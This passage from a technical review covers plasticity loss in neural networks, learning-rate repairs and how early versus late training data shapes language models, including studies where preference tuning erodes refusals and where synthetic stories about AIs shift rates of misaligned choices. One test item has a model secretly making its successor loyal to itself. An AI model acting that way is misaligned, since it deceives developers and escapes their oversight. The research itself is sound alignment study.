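Wang and colleagues also saved small networks at many points during continual training. They tested how well each measure predicted which of two saved versions would improve more in a single step on a new task. On shuffled digits, predictions based on effective rank were correct 86% of the time. Those based on the share of active units were correct only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The best predictor, at 91%, combined the size of the gradient on the new task with its consistency across batches.

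In those experiments, networks became better at learning new tasks before they became worse, so a network with random weights is not always the most plastic one. Wang and colleagues suggest that early tasks temporarily made similar later ones easier.

Tests of remedies also suggest that plasticity loss has more than one cause. When Prakash and colleagues rewarded a high effective rank during training, networks still lost plasticity on all four test problems. Penalising large weights worked on three, and combining the two methods worked on all four.

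### Gradual change does less harm

Most experiments on plasticity loss switch abruptly from one task to the next, but the world usually changes more slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) tests whether the abruptness matters.

In one experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for images of digits, and each new task brought new labels. When the labels switched abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. In the gradual version, each old label changed step by step into an equal weighting of all the digits, and then into the new label. With 50 small steps between tasks, accuracy stayed close to 100%, with a minor decline after about task 35. With only two steps, accuracy clearly declined, but less than with an abrupt switch.

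Fading the labels makes a network unlearn the old ones before it learns the new ones, and this unlearning might itself help. But a method without that intermediate stage also worked. Liu and Mou gradually replaced the old task's examples with examples from the new task, which preserved plasticity in a small transformer that had to learn a new cipher for every task.

They suggest that a small change in the data moves the valleys of the loss only slightly, so a network can stay in its valley as it moves. After an abrupt change, the network may land in a poor valley and get stuck. They prove that a network can stay in a good valley through gradual change if each step only slightly stretches or rotates the loss landscape. This assumption excludes the hardest cases, in which a good valley becomes shallower or disappears.

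The networks that changed gradually went through just as many tasks, yet most stayed plastic. In these small, artificial problems, long training was not enough to cause severe damage.

### Eight languages in turn

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models on real text. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle. Some models went through as many as 48 cycles.

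After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded it. They chose Vietnamese because it differs from the other eight languages, so earlier training should give little direct help. They measured learning speed by the area under the loss curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster. They also restarted the optimiser and returned the learning rate to the same constant level for each new language, so that neither leftover optimiser state nor a lower learning rate could explain a decline in learning speed.

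The eight models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, or weights, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. At first, further training made the larger models faster at learning Vietnamese. In every model, this trend eventually reversed. The researchers estimated when the reversal began, counting each 5-billion-token block of one language as a task, and fitted a formula to the results:

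$$T = 0.000013\,P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks before the reversal and $P$ is the number of parameters. The formula captures the general trend but misses some models by a wide margin:

| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
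| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 27.7 million, which gives an onset of about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. For 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens. Some developers already train past the predicted onset. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, and the formula gives an onset of about 10 trillion for a model of that size.

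The formula implies that doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tasks before onset by only about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing model size brings diminishing returns. The data support this only weakly. The exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, so a value of 1, which would mean no diminishing returns, is less than two standard errors away. A straight line through the same eight points predicts an onset of about 370 tasks at 1 billion parameters, almost the same as the formula. The line was less accurate than the formula, however, at predicting models left out of the fit. Both predictions are for a model three times larger than any in the experiment.

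### How much plasticity the models lost

The measured effects are small. Before the reversal, the area under the Vietnamese loss curve had fallen by about 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by a little over 1.5% in the largest. The choice of earlier language could matter as much, since training a 27-million-parameter model first on Japanese instead of English made the area about 2% larger.

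The reversal also begins before earlier training becomes a handicap. In the 27-million-parameter model, it began after 16 tasks, or 80 billion tokens, but the model became slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been after its first cycle only at about 320 billion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also eventually lost plasticity, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of task. This is the most direct evidence in language models that long training alone can cause the loss, because the data was neither bad at the start nor switched later.

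The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of the constant mixture to become slower at learning Vietnamese than in its first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated. This fits the idea that abrupt changes speed up the loss of the ability to learn. However, the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens of the mixture but after 40 billion tokens of alternating languages.

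None of the familiar symptoms of plasticity loss explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell for twelve cycles as plasticity worsened. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens. Heads that focused on very few tokens, or on all of them equally, became more common in some models as plasticity fell, but not in others.

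### Overtrained models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report what looks like the same problem in a larger model. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, and was about as good overall as a version with half as much pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model had kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens.

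They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula is consistent with both results. That is only weak support, since the formula predicts an onset at 9 trillion tokens and the test stopped at 3 trillion. The two groups also measured different things.

Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. They trained small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss on ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make language models less stable during fine-tuning.

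A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. As in the pathway model, such a network learns strong modes first and weak ones later. Suppose each of its two weight matrices is $d$ by $d$, and someone adds random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. Learning a mode of strength $\sigma$ removes an error of $\sigma^2$, but the larger weights that carry the mode amplify the noise, which adds an error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The net change in the loss is

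$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

If $d$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, learning a mode of strength 4 removes 16 units of error and adds 8. Learning a mode of strength 1 removes 1 unit and adds 2, so it leaves the disturbed network with more error. Because the network learns weak modes last, pretraining eventually reaches a point where each new mode increases the error after the disturbance, even though it reduces the error of the undisturbed network.

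### Fragile or rigid?

A fragile chatbot might learn a shop's new products well but become worse at arithmetic, whereas a rigid one would learn the products poorly. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining harmed some of its other abilities but not its scores on the image task.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can protect a fragile model by keeping the changes to its weights small. Those changes may then be too small for the model to learn the new task well, so a fragile model can look rigid. In some of the small-model experiments, the models with the longest pretraining did worse even on the new task when fine-tuned at their best learning rate.

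*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to learning rate decay during pretraining, which leaves a model in a sharply curved region of the loss. This fits with Yano and colleagues' finding that models pretrained without decay did better after fine-tuning. But Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all the small models they pretrained, and the models trained for longer were still more fragile. The length of training also seems to matter.

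A less abrupt switch from pretraining to fine-tuning reduces the harm from overtraining. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B while gradually shifting the training objective from pretraining text to instructions. In other runs, they mixed in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning. With either method, the models learned to follow instructions well and suffered less from overtraining than after an abrupt switch.

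## Whether the damage from a bad start is permanent

Achille and colleagues claimed that no amount of further training can overcome the damage from training on blurred images early on. If long training only makes a network rigid, changing how it trains afterwards should undo most of the damage. Researchers have tried several such changes, and most work at least partly, though they differ in how much useful learning they destroy.

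### Warm starts

A company that receives new data every day would save time by continuing to train yesterday's model instead of starting again from random weights. This is a warm start, and it works well for simple models such as logistic regression. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it can harm neural networks. They trained networks on a random half of a dataset until they fitted it, then on the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained networks with random weights on the whole dataset from the start. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 on new images, using the Adam optimiser:

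| Dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of network fitted the training images equally well. The warm start had harmed generalisation, the ability to handle new examples.

The first half of the data was a random sample of the same photographs, so a start can be bad simply because the first dataset is small. Even a few epochs on that half were enough to lower the final accuracy. Weight decay and other regularisation helped warm-started and fresh networks alike, so the gap between them remained.

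### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Ash and Adams proposed a simple repair called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise $p$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + p$$

They tested it on a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the network was as accurate as one retrained from random weights each time new images arrived, and trained much faster.

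In their explanation, a trained network is very confident about images it has already seen, so those images produce almost no gradient. New images that it gets wrong produce large gradients and dominate the next round of training. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the final scores by $\lambda^L$, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence.

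Suppose a three-layer network chooses between two categories, and the correct one leads by 10 points on an old image. The network gives the wrong category a probability of about 0.00005, which is also the size of the error signal that drives learning. Multiplying each layer's weights by $\lambda = 0.6$ shrinks the lead to $10 \times 0.6^3 = 2.16$ and raises the error signal to about 0.10. For a new image that the network gets wrong by the same margin, the signal falls only from about 1 to 0.90. Shrinking therefore reduces the ratio of the new image's signal to the old one's from about 22,000 to about 9.

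Lower confidence cannot be the whole explanation, though. Shrinking only the last layer and penalising confident answers during training both make a network less confident, but neither closed the gap. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking slowed training drastically and did not fully close the gap.

Ash and Adams also trained networks on one dataset and then on part of a different one. The warm start often helped when the second dataset was small and hurt when it was large. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of a warm start and a random start, so a developer would not need to know in advance which of the two would work better.

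### Restoring the learning rate

Ash and Adams also searched for learning rates and batch sizes that would close the gap without shrinking the weights. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights were also barely correlated with their starting weights, which suggests that further training had erased what they learned in the first round.

In 2025, Pawlak tested how the learning rate affects the damage from warm starts and early blur, using one set-up for both. In the warm start, ResNet-18 trained first on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set, and then on the full set for 160 epochs. When the learning rate kept falling throughout, the warm start did more lasting harm than any of the image corruptions. Resetting the rate to its initial value of 0.1 at the switch to the full set eliminated this harm. The same reset greatly reduced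 the damage from early blur but did not eliminate it.

So the larger gap was easier to repair, possibly because the 1,000 images were sharp. A network that memorises them can still develop some filters for fine detail, while a network trained on blurred images has to build those filters later.

Restarting at a higher learning rate worked better. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of bad data made the damage worse, because the ordinary schedule would still have had the rate at 0.054 or 0.030, respectively. The successful restarts gave the network a full second training run, so they saved no time compared with starting again from random weights.

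Pawlak concludes that a restart helps less when only some categories were corrupted early in training, but gives no figure for the difference.

### A constant learning rate can be too low

The critical period that Achille and colleagues found at a constant learning rate of 0.001 might seem to contradict Pawlak's result, but a constant rate can still be too low to repair the damage. A rough way to compare schedules is to add up the learning rate over the 160 epochs of sharp images, since this limits how far gradients of a given size can move the weights. The usual schedule for their main network started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch. If the blur lasts $t_0$ epochs, the total is

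$$\sum_{k=0}^{159} 0.05 \times 0.97^{\,t_0+k} \approx 1.65 \times 0.97^{\,t_0}$$

| Length of blur | Falling rate | Constant 0.001 | Restart at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 0.16 | 1.65 |
| 40 epochs | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.65 |
| 100 epochs | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.65 |

With a constant learning rate, the total learning rate, summed over the training steps on sharp images, was about a tenth of what it would have been if the schedule had been restarted. After a long period of training on blurred images, this was only slightly more than the total under the falling schedule.

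The total also leaves out the effect of single large steps. Plain gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most $2/\eta$, which is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 40 at 0.05. A large step can therefore push a network out of a steep valley that small steps would never leave, so training ten times as long at 0.001 might not help.

The two results are therefore compatible. Achille and colleagues did not try raising the learning rate after removing the blur, so their evidence supports the claim that ordinary training does not undo the damage, but not the stronger claim that nothing can.

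### The link with delayed generalisation

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting them right. Researchers call this grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) argues that grokking and recovery from a bad start depend on the same process, in which the network replaces features that fit its old data with features that generalise.

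A small transformer trained at a low learning rate to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible sums, memorised those sums but did not generalise to the rest. Raising the rate to 0.01 made it generalise, even when the change came after several hundred thousand training steps, but raising it to only 0.001 did not.

The important quantity was the effective learning rate, which falls as the weights grow. In a warm-start experiment on CIFAR-10, Lyle and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate when the full data arrived and kept rescaling the weights to their original size. The network then reached the same final accuracy whether it had started with 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Without the rescaling, the weights grew during the first round of training, and updates of a similar size changed the network's features less in the second.

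This may also help explain shrink and perturb. In layers followed by normalisation, shrinking the weights to 60% of their size multiplies the effective learning rate by about 2.8 under gradient descent and 1.7 under Adam. Shrinking only the last layer may have failed because it leaves the effective rate of the earlier layers unchanged. Lyle and colleagues similarly found that changing the last layer's learning rate made no noticeable difference as long as the earlier layers kept theirs.

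A high effective learning rate makes features change, but not necessarily for the better. When the researchers added layer normalisation to the small transformer, a high rate was no longer enough to make it generalise, and they also had to keep the normalisation layers' scale weights small. In agents that play Atari, repeatedly raising the rate made learning unstable in some games. The best results came from raising it several times early in training and then keeping it low.

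### Evening out the weights

*FIRE* proposes a repair that changes the weights as little as possible while restoring a useful property of good random starts. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with the closest matrix whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \|W-\widetilde W\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde W^\top \widetilde W = I$$

The solution is $\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$. In the singular value decomposition used earlier for linear networks, this keeps the matrix's input and output patterns but sets all their strengths to 1. A layer that carried one pattern at a strength of 10 and another at 0.1 would now carry both at 1. Weak patterns grow slowly in a deep linear network, so evening out the strengths would help it learn patterns that were underrepresented in its early data. But the layer no longer records which patterns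 mattered most.

The researchers tested this method on networks that had first been trained on 10% of their images. It beat shrink and perturb on two convolutional networks and roughly matched it on a small image transformer, where a third method did better than both. It also beat shrink and perturb when used between two stages of pretraining a language model with about 100 million weights, even when the first stage had gone on far too long.

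Continual backpropagation, which had kept Dohare and colleagues' networks able to learn new tasks, did poorly in the image tests. A method can keep a network able to fit new training data without helping it generalise.

In the image and language tests, the old data remained available during the second stage, so the results do not show how much knowledge would survive the repair without relearning. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) studies a more selective reset, which targets only pretrained weights close to zero because they are the least likely to affect the output.

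### Learning a second language

After childhood, people usually find it harder to master a second language, but they are also less likely to lose their first language if they stop hearing it. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models behave the same way. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two transformers with roughly 130 million weights each, on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of German or Finnish. Some models learned English only after six passes through the other language, while others alternated between the two from the start.

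Models that started English late learned it as well as those that started early, or slightly better, whereas a critical period should have made them learn it less well. They also forgot almost all of their first language, and training on that language for 48 passes instead of six did not prevent a substantial loss.

The researchers could produce the human pattern by making the models less plastic. During training on English, they added a penalty for changing weights that had high Fisher information for the first language. Up to a constant factor, the penalty was

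$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of first-language training and $F_i$ is its Fisher information. The models then remembered more of their first language and learned English much less well.

However, Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate when training on English began, which is essentially Pawlak's repair. They acknowledge that this may have made their models artificially plastic. Their result shows that a language model can learn a second language well if the learning rate is restarted, but not that it could do so at the low learning rate reached by the end of an ordinary training run.

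The speech models that Plantinga and colleagues trained also learned a second language well. A learning-rate restart cannot explain this, because their learning rate never decayed. But the first language may have been unusually easy to overwrite, because the models never trained on it at the full learning rate. The warmup lasted 12,000 updates, and they spent at most 8,400 on the first language.

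An early language can harm a later one without any sign of a critical period. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained versions of a speech model called HuBERT on recordings of adults talking to young children. They used Japanese or French recordings for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then English ones for 120,000. They then tested whether the models could tell apart similar English sounds, such as "dig" and "dog". Models with more training in the first language generally did as well as those with less, or better, which is the reverse of what happened with blurred images. But all the models trained on a first language did worse than models trained only on English.

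Poor labels, rather than rigid weights, may have caused the damage. HuBERT learns by predicting labels for short stretches of sound, and in the English stage those labels came from the model trained on the first language. A poorly trained first model would have supplied poor labels, which would also explain why the shortest first stages did the most harm.

### The cost of undoing a bad start

Anyone who still has the data can undo a bad start by giving the network new random weights and training it again, as researchers do with reinforcement-learning agents. For a large language model, this would mean repeating all of pretraining, so developers need repairs that remove the damage and keep most of what the model has learned.

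Raising the learning rate is a fairly blunt way to do this. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss in each. With a higher rate during the Spanish stage, the models reached that loss faster but forgot more English. Replay, which mixes some old data into the new training, prevented much of this forgetting and made higher rates usable. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) also reports that tripling a constant learning rate caused markedly more forgetting, especially without replay.

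Large language models may not need a full restart to learn from new data. *TiC-LM* (2025) repeatedly updated language models with newer web text. The best maximum learning rate for each update was a thirtieth of the original, and replaying older data was essential to limit forgetting. The updated models outperformed a series of models retrained from scratch while using 62% less computation. However, they had begun with ordinary text and had no particular fault to correct.

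However, raising the learning rate modestly may not restore all of a model's plasticity. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models whose learning rate had decayed less during pretraining reached a lower loss on new data, even when the researchers raised the rate again before training on that data.

Developers can also make a model easier to change before they know what will need repair. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studied small language models that learned to write code after pretraining. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning code and remembering earlier material. Before the code training, the resulting model was slightly worse than the best one, which had its learning rate lowered over the last 20%.

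Replaying old data can bring back the damage if that data caused it. A shop that raised its chatbot's learning rate to stop it apologising could replay old transcripts to preserve what the chatbot knew about its products, but this would teach it to apologise again unless the shop removed the apologies first. Editing them out is easy when every reply opens with one, but much harder when a habit is spread across trillions of tokens in forms nobody has catalogued.

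## Whether early or late training data leaves the stronger mark in language models

If the most recent training has the most influence, developers could correct much of a bad start by choosing carefully what a model trains on last. Lu and colleagues' experiments support a strong version of this view, because the final text had little visible effect until further training brought it out. Other researchers have found that a skill survives later training better when the model is first exposed to it early, but the models they compare usually differ in other ways too.

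### A difference that stays hidden at first

Lu and colleagues made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, as it stood after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, using a different kind of text for each: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussion of how AI systems should behave, or safety text. The safety text presented harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

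At that point the copies refused harmful requests at similar rates, 89.5% for the one trained on web text and 88.2% for the one trained on safety text. The researchers then gave every copy the same preference tuning, on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, but the copies began to refuse less often. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points to about 57%, and the safety-text copy's fell by 24.0 points to about 64%.

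The gap does not depend on preference tuning, since it also appeared when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web-text copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text copy lost 6.1. The same contrast appeared in a second family of models, Pythia, although those copies did not start at the same level. In the one run where the researchers checked, preference tuning changed both copies' weights by the same relative amount, which suggests that the safety text did not simply make the weights harder to move.

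The content of the final text mattered, but its effects are hard to explain simply. The discussion of AI behaviour contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the copy trained on safety text was probably not just repeating familiar phrases. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, although it has no obvious connection with refusal. After preference tuning, the copy trained on educational text had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety-text copy.

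The safety text mainly preserved a general readiness to refuse. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Lu and colleagues also looked for wider effects, such as a change in how readily the models flattered users, but the ranking of the copies depended on the scoring method. Their result concerns how well one behaviour survives and gives no evidence of a broader change in values.

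### Swapping the order

Lu and colleagues trained copies of a model on 500 million tokens each of safety text and filtered web text, in both orders. Preference tuning then lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. Copies trained only on web text lost about as much as those that saw the safety text first. The gap between the two orders appeared in all three sets of harmful requests.

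This experiment is the cleanest evidence that later data leaves the stronger mark in language models, but neither text it compared came early in training. One came at the end of pretraining, and the other just 500 million tokens before the end, after 49 billion tokens of other data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of early data.

The effect also shrank as the final text became a smaller share of the whole. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with later versions of the same model:

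| Pretraining before the final text | Final text as a share of that | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.1% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.01% | 0.5 points |

The middle figure varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, that the true effect could be zero. The last figure is hard to interpret because, after 4 trillion tokens, both copies still refused more than 99% of the requests in one of the three sets even after preference tuning, so there was little loss to prevent. However, shrinking the final text at the 49-billion-token point had a similar result. The protection was still clear with 50 million tokens of safety text but nearly vanished with 5 million.

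Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, so a final text of the size Lu and colleagues used would probably have little effect on a current model. To make up 1% of a 10-trillion-token training run, the text would have to be 100 billion tokens long, about the length of a whole midtraining stage.

### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model behaves like the AI systems described in its training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In some models, about 1% of the text at both stages consisted of synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly.

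The researchers measured the effect with 4,174 questions, each offering the model two courses of action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. A model trained without synthetic text chose the misaligned action, meaning the one its developers would not want, 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with synthetic text about well-behaved AIs.

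Those percentages come from questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the models had learned more than particular answers. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped less, lowering the rate to 31% on questions with matching documents and 22% on those without. Text about badly behaved AIs raised the rate to 51% on questions with matching documents and left it unchanged on the others.

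All the models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Afterwards, the model with no synthetic text chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model with text about well-behaved AIs, a smaller difference than before but still a large one.

The mismatch between the post-training data and the test questions helps explain this persistence. The safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse and toxic language, while the questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Post-training therefore did not address much of the tested behaviour, and early structure tends to survive where later data do not contradict it. Tice and colleagues also note that they used no reinforcement learning, which most developers now rely on heavily, and that two-option questions measure what a model would choose, not what it would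 do in a long task.

### Adding the text throughout or at the end

Tice and colleagues also varied when the synthetic text appeared. Some models saw it throughout pretraining and midtraining. Others saw it only in midtraining, or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the very end, half of which was synthetic. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training:

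| Where the synthetic text appeared | Synthetic tokens | Well-behaved AIs: before | After | Badly behaved AIs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, later text had the stronger effect in both directions, even though the models that saw it throughout had trained on eleven times as much. The learning rate probably contributed to this large recency effect. Midtraining and the extra stage each restarted the rate at three-quarters of its pretraining peak, so the weights could still change a lot when the models trained on the late text.

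Post-training then changed the ranking. Misaligned choices rose by only 4 points in the model that had seen good examples throughout, compared with 18 and 14 points in the two late models. The wording of the questions also changed between the two tests, but the pattern holds under other wordings. The effect of the longer exposure was therefore weaker at first but more durable. Because longer exposure also meant an extra 5 billion tokens, it is impossible to tell whether the early start or the additional data made the effect last.

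After post-training, 13.2% and 15.2% are close enough that the ranking depends on details such as the prompt. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining data, the extra final stage did better than exposure throughout, 11.9% against 15.6%. When a prompt told the same models that they were AI assistants, exposure throughout did better, 10.6% against 14.5%. The researchers could afford only one training run for each condition. They conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding such text late, which would let them improve an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

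Late exposure to synthetic text about badly behaved AIs left models more misaligned after post-training, as expected, but exposure throughout training left them less misaligned than if they had seen no synthetic text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples may make the behaviour easier for post-training to correct. However, the rate of misalignment had already fallen sharply near the start of midtraining, while the model was still seeing the same proportion of bad examples, and they have no explanation for that. If the result holds up, early exposure to a behaviour can make a model less likely to show it later. Simple views that either early or late data has the stronger effect don't predict this.

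Further training can erase the effect of text added late. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The effect may have been so fragile because the documents contained only about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues added late. The comparison between the two formats is also weaker because the question-and-answer version trained on far less relevant text, about 0.2 million tokens.

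### Mixing later data into pretraining

A developer with a small, valuable dataset, perhaps on medicine, must decide whether to save it for fine-tuning or mix some of it into pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues for the earlier exposure. It reports that models trained on a small share of the specialised data during pretraining, and then fine-tuned on it, outperformed models trained on it only during fine-tuning.

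Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked how long the benefit lasts. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text. For some models, pretraining also included one pass through part or all of a collection of text about music. They then trained all the models on the music text until the models stopped improving, and fine-tuned them on chemistry, which made them worse at predicting music text.

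Seeing more music during pretraining made almost no difference right after the music stage, but models that had seen more of it had forgotten less after the chemistry stage. As in the refusal experiments by Lu and colleagues, testing a model right after one stage did not show how it would respond to the next.

The models with early exposure had trained on more music in total, which alone might have explained the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every model saw each piece of music text exactly once, either during pretraining or in the music stage. Moving more of the text into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. The researchers conclude that the best plan is to mix some of the data into pretraining to make the skill last and save the rest for a dedicated stage to make it strong.

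Early exposure gave better retention even among models that performed equally well on the new task, so the models with early exposure weren't remembering music simply because they had learned less chemistry. This held across a range of learning rates and when instruction-following replaced music or chemistry. Models with 1 billion weights showed a similar pattern. All of these results concern supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether early exposure would also protect a skill from reinforcement learning.

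### Why mixing might protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, much like those used earlier to study critical periods. In their account, a model can get better at music by altering features that other tasks also use, which chemistry training may then change again, or by building features that only music activates, which chemistry training doesn't change.

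Take one music-only feature, with strength $\beta$ in the music data, and suppose that music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples. The feature's current strength $K$ then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = 2\alpha K(\beta - K)$$

This is the earlier two-layer growth equation with an extra factor of $\alpha$, because only music examples contain the relevant inputs. A feature of strength 10 that starts at 0.01 is half learned after 0.35 units of time if every example is about music, and after about 35 if music makes up 1% of pretraining. A long pretraining run can therefore build a strong feature even if only a small share of the data is about music. With no music, $\alpha$ is zero and the feature never grows. During chemistry training $\alpha$ is zero again, so $K$ does not change.

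The theory shows how a separate feature could protect a skill, but it is less convincing about why early exposure to music produces more such features than a dedicated music stage does. Feng and colleagues prove that a feature that is exactly zero stays at zero, so without early exposure the model must alter its shared features instead. But weights in a real network are seldom exactly zero, and if $K$ starts even slightly above zero, training only on music examples should build the feature quickly.

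Alternatively, mixing specialised text with other data may matter more than introducing it early. Music text in pretraining is mixed with other data, which may lead the model to learn features that help with music without harming other tasks. Two other findings suggest this. In the 135-million-weight models, Feng and colleagues improved retention further by mixing 1% of general web text into the music stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* also reports that a model can see specialised text many more times before overfitting when that text is mixed with general data than when it is used alone in fine-tuning.

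### When to start safety training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. The models that did not receive safety data from the start began with text free of harmful content. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For some models, harmful passages also carried a special warning tag.

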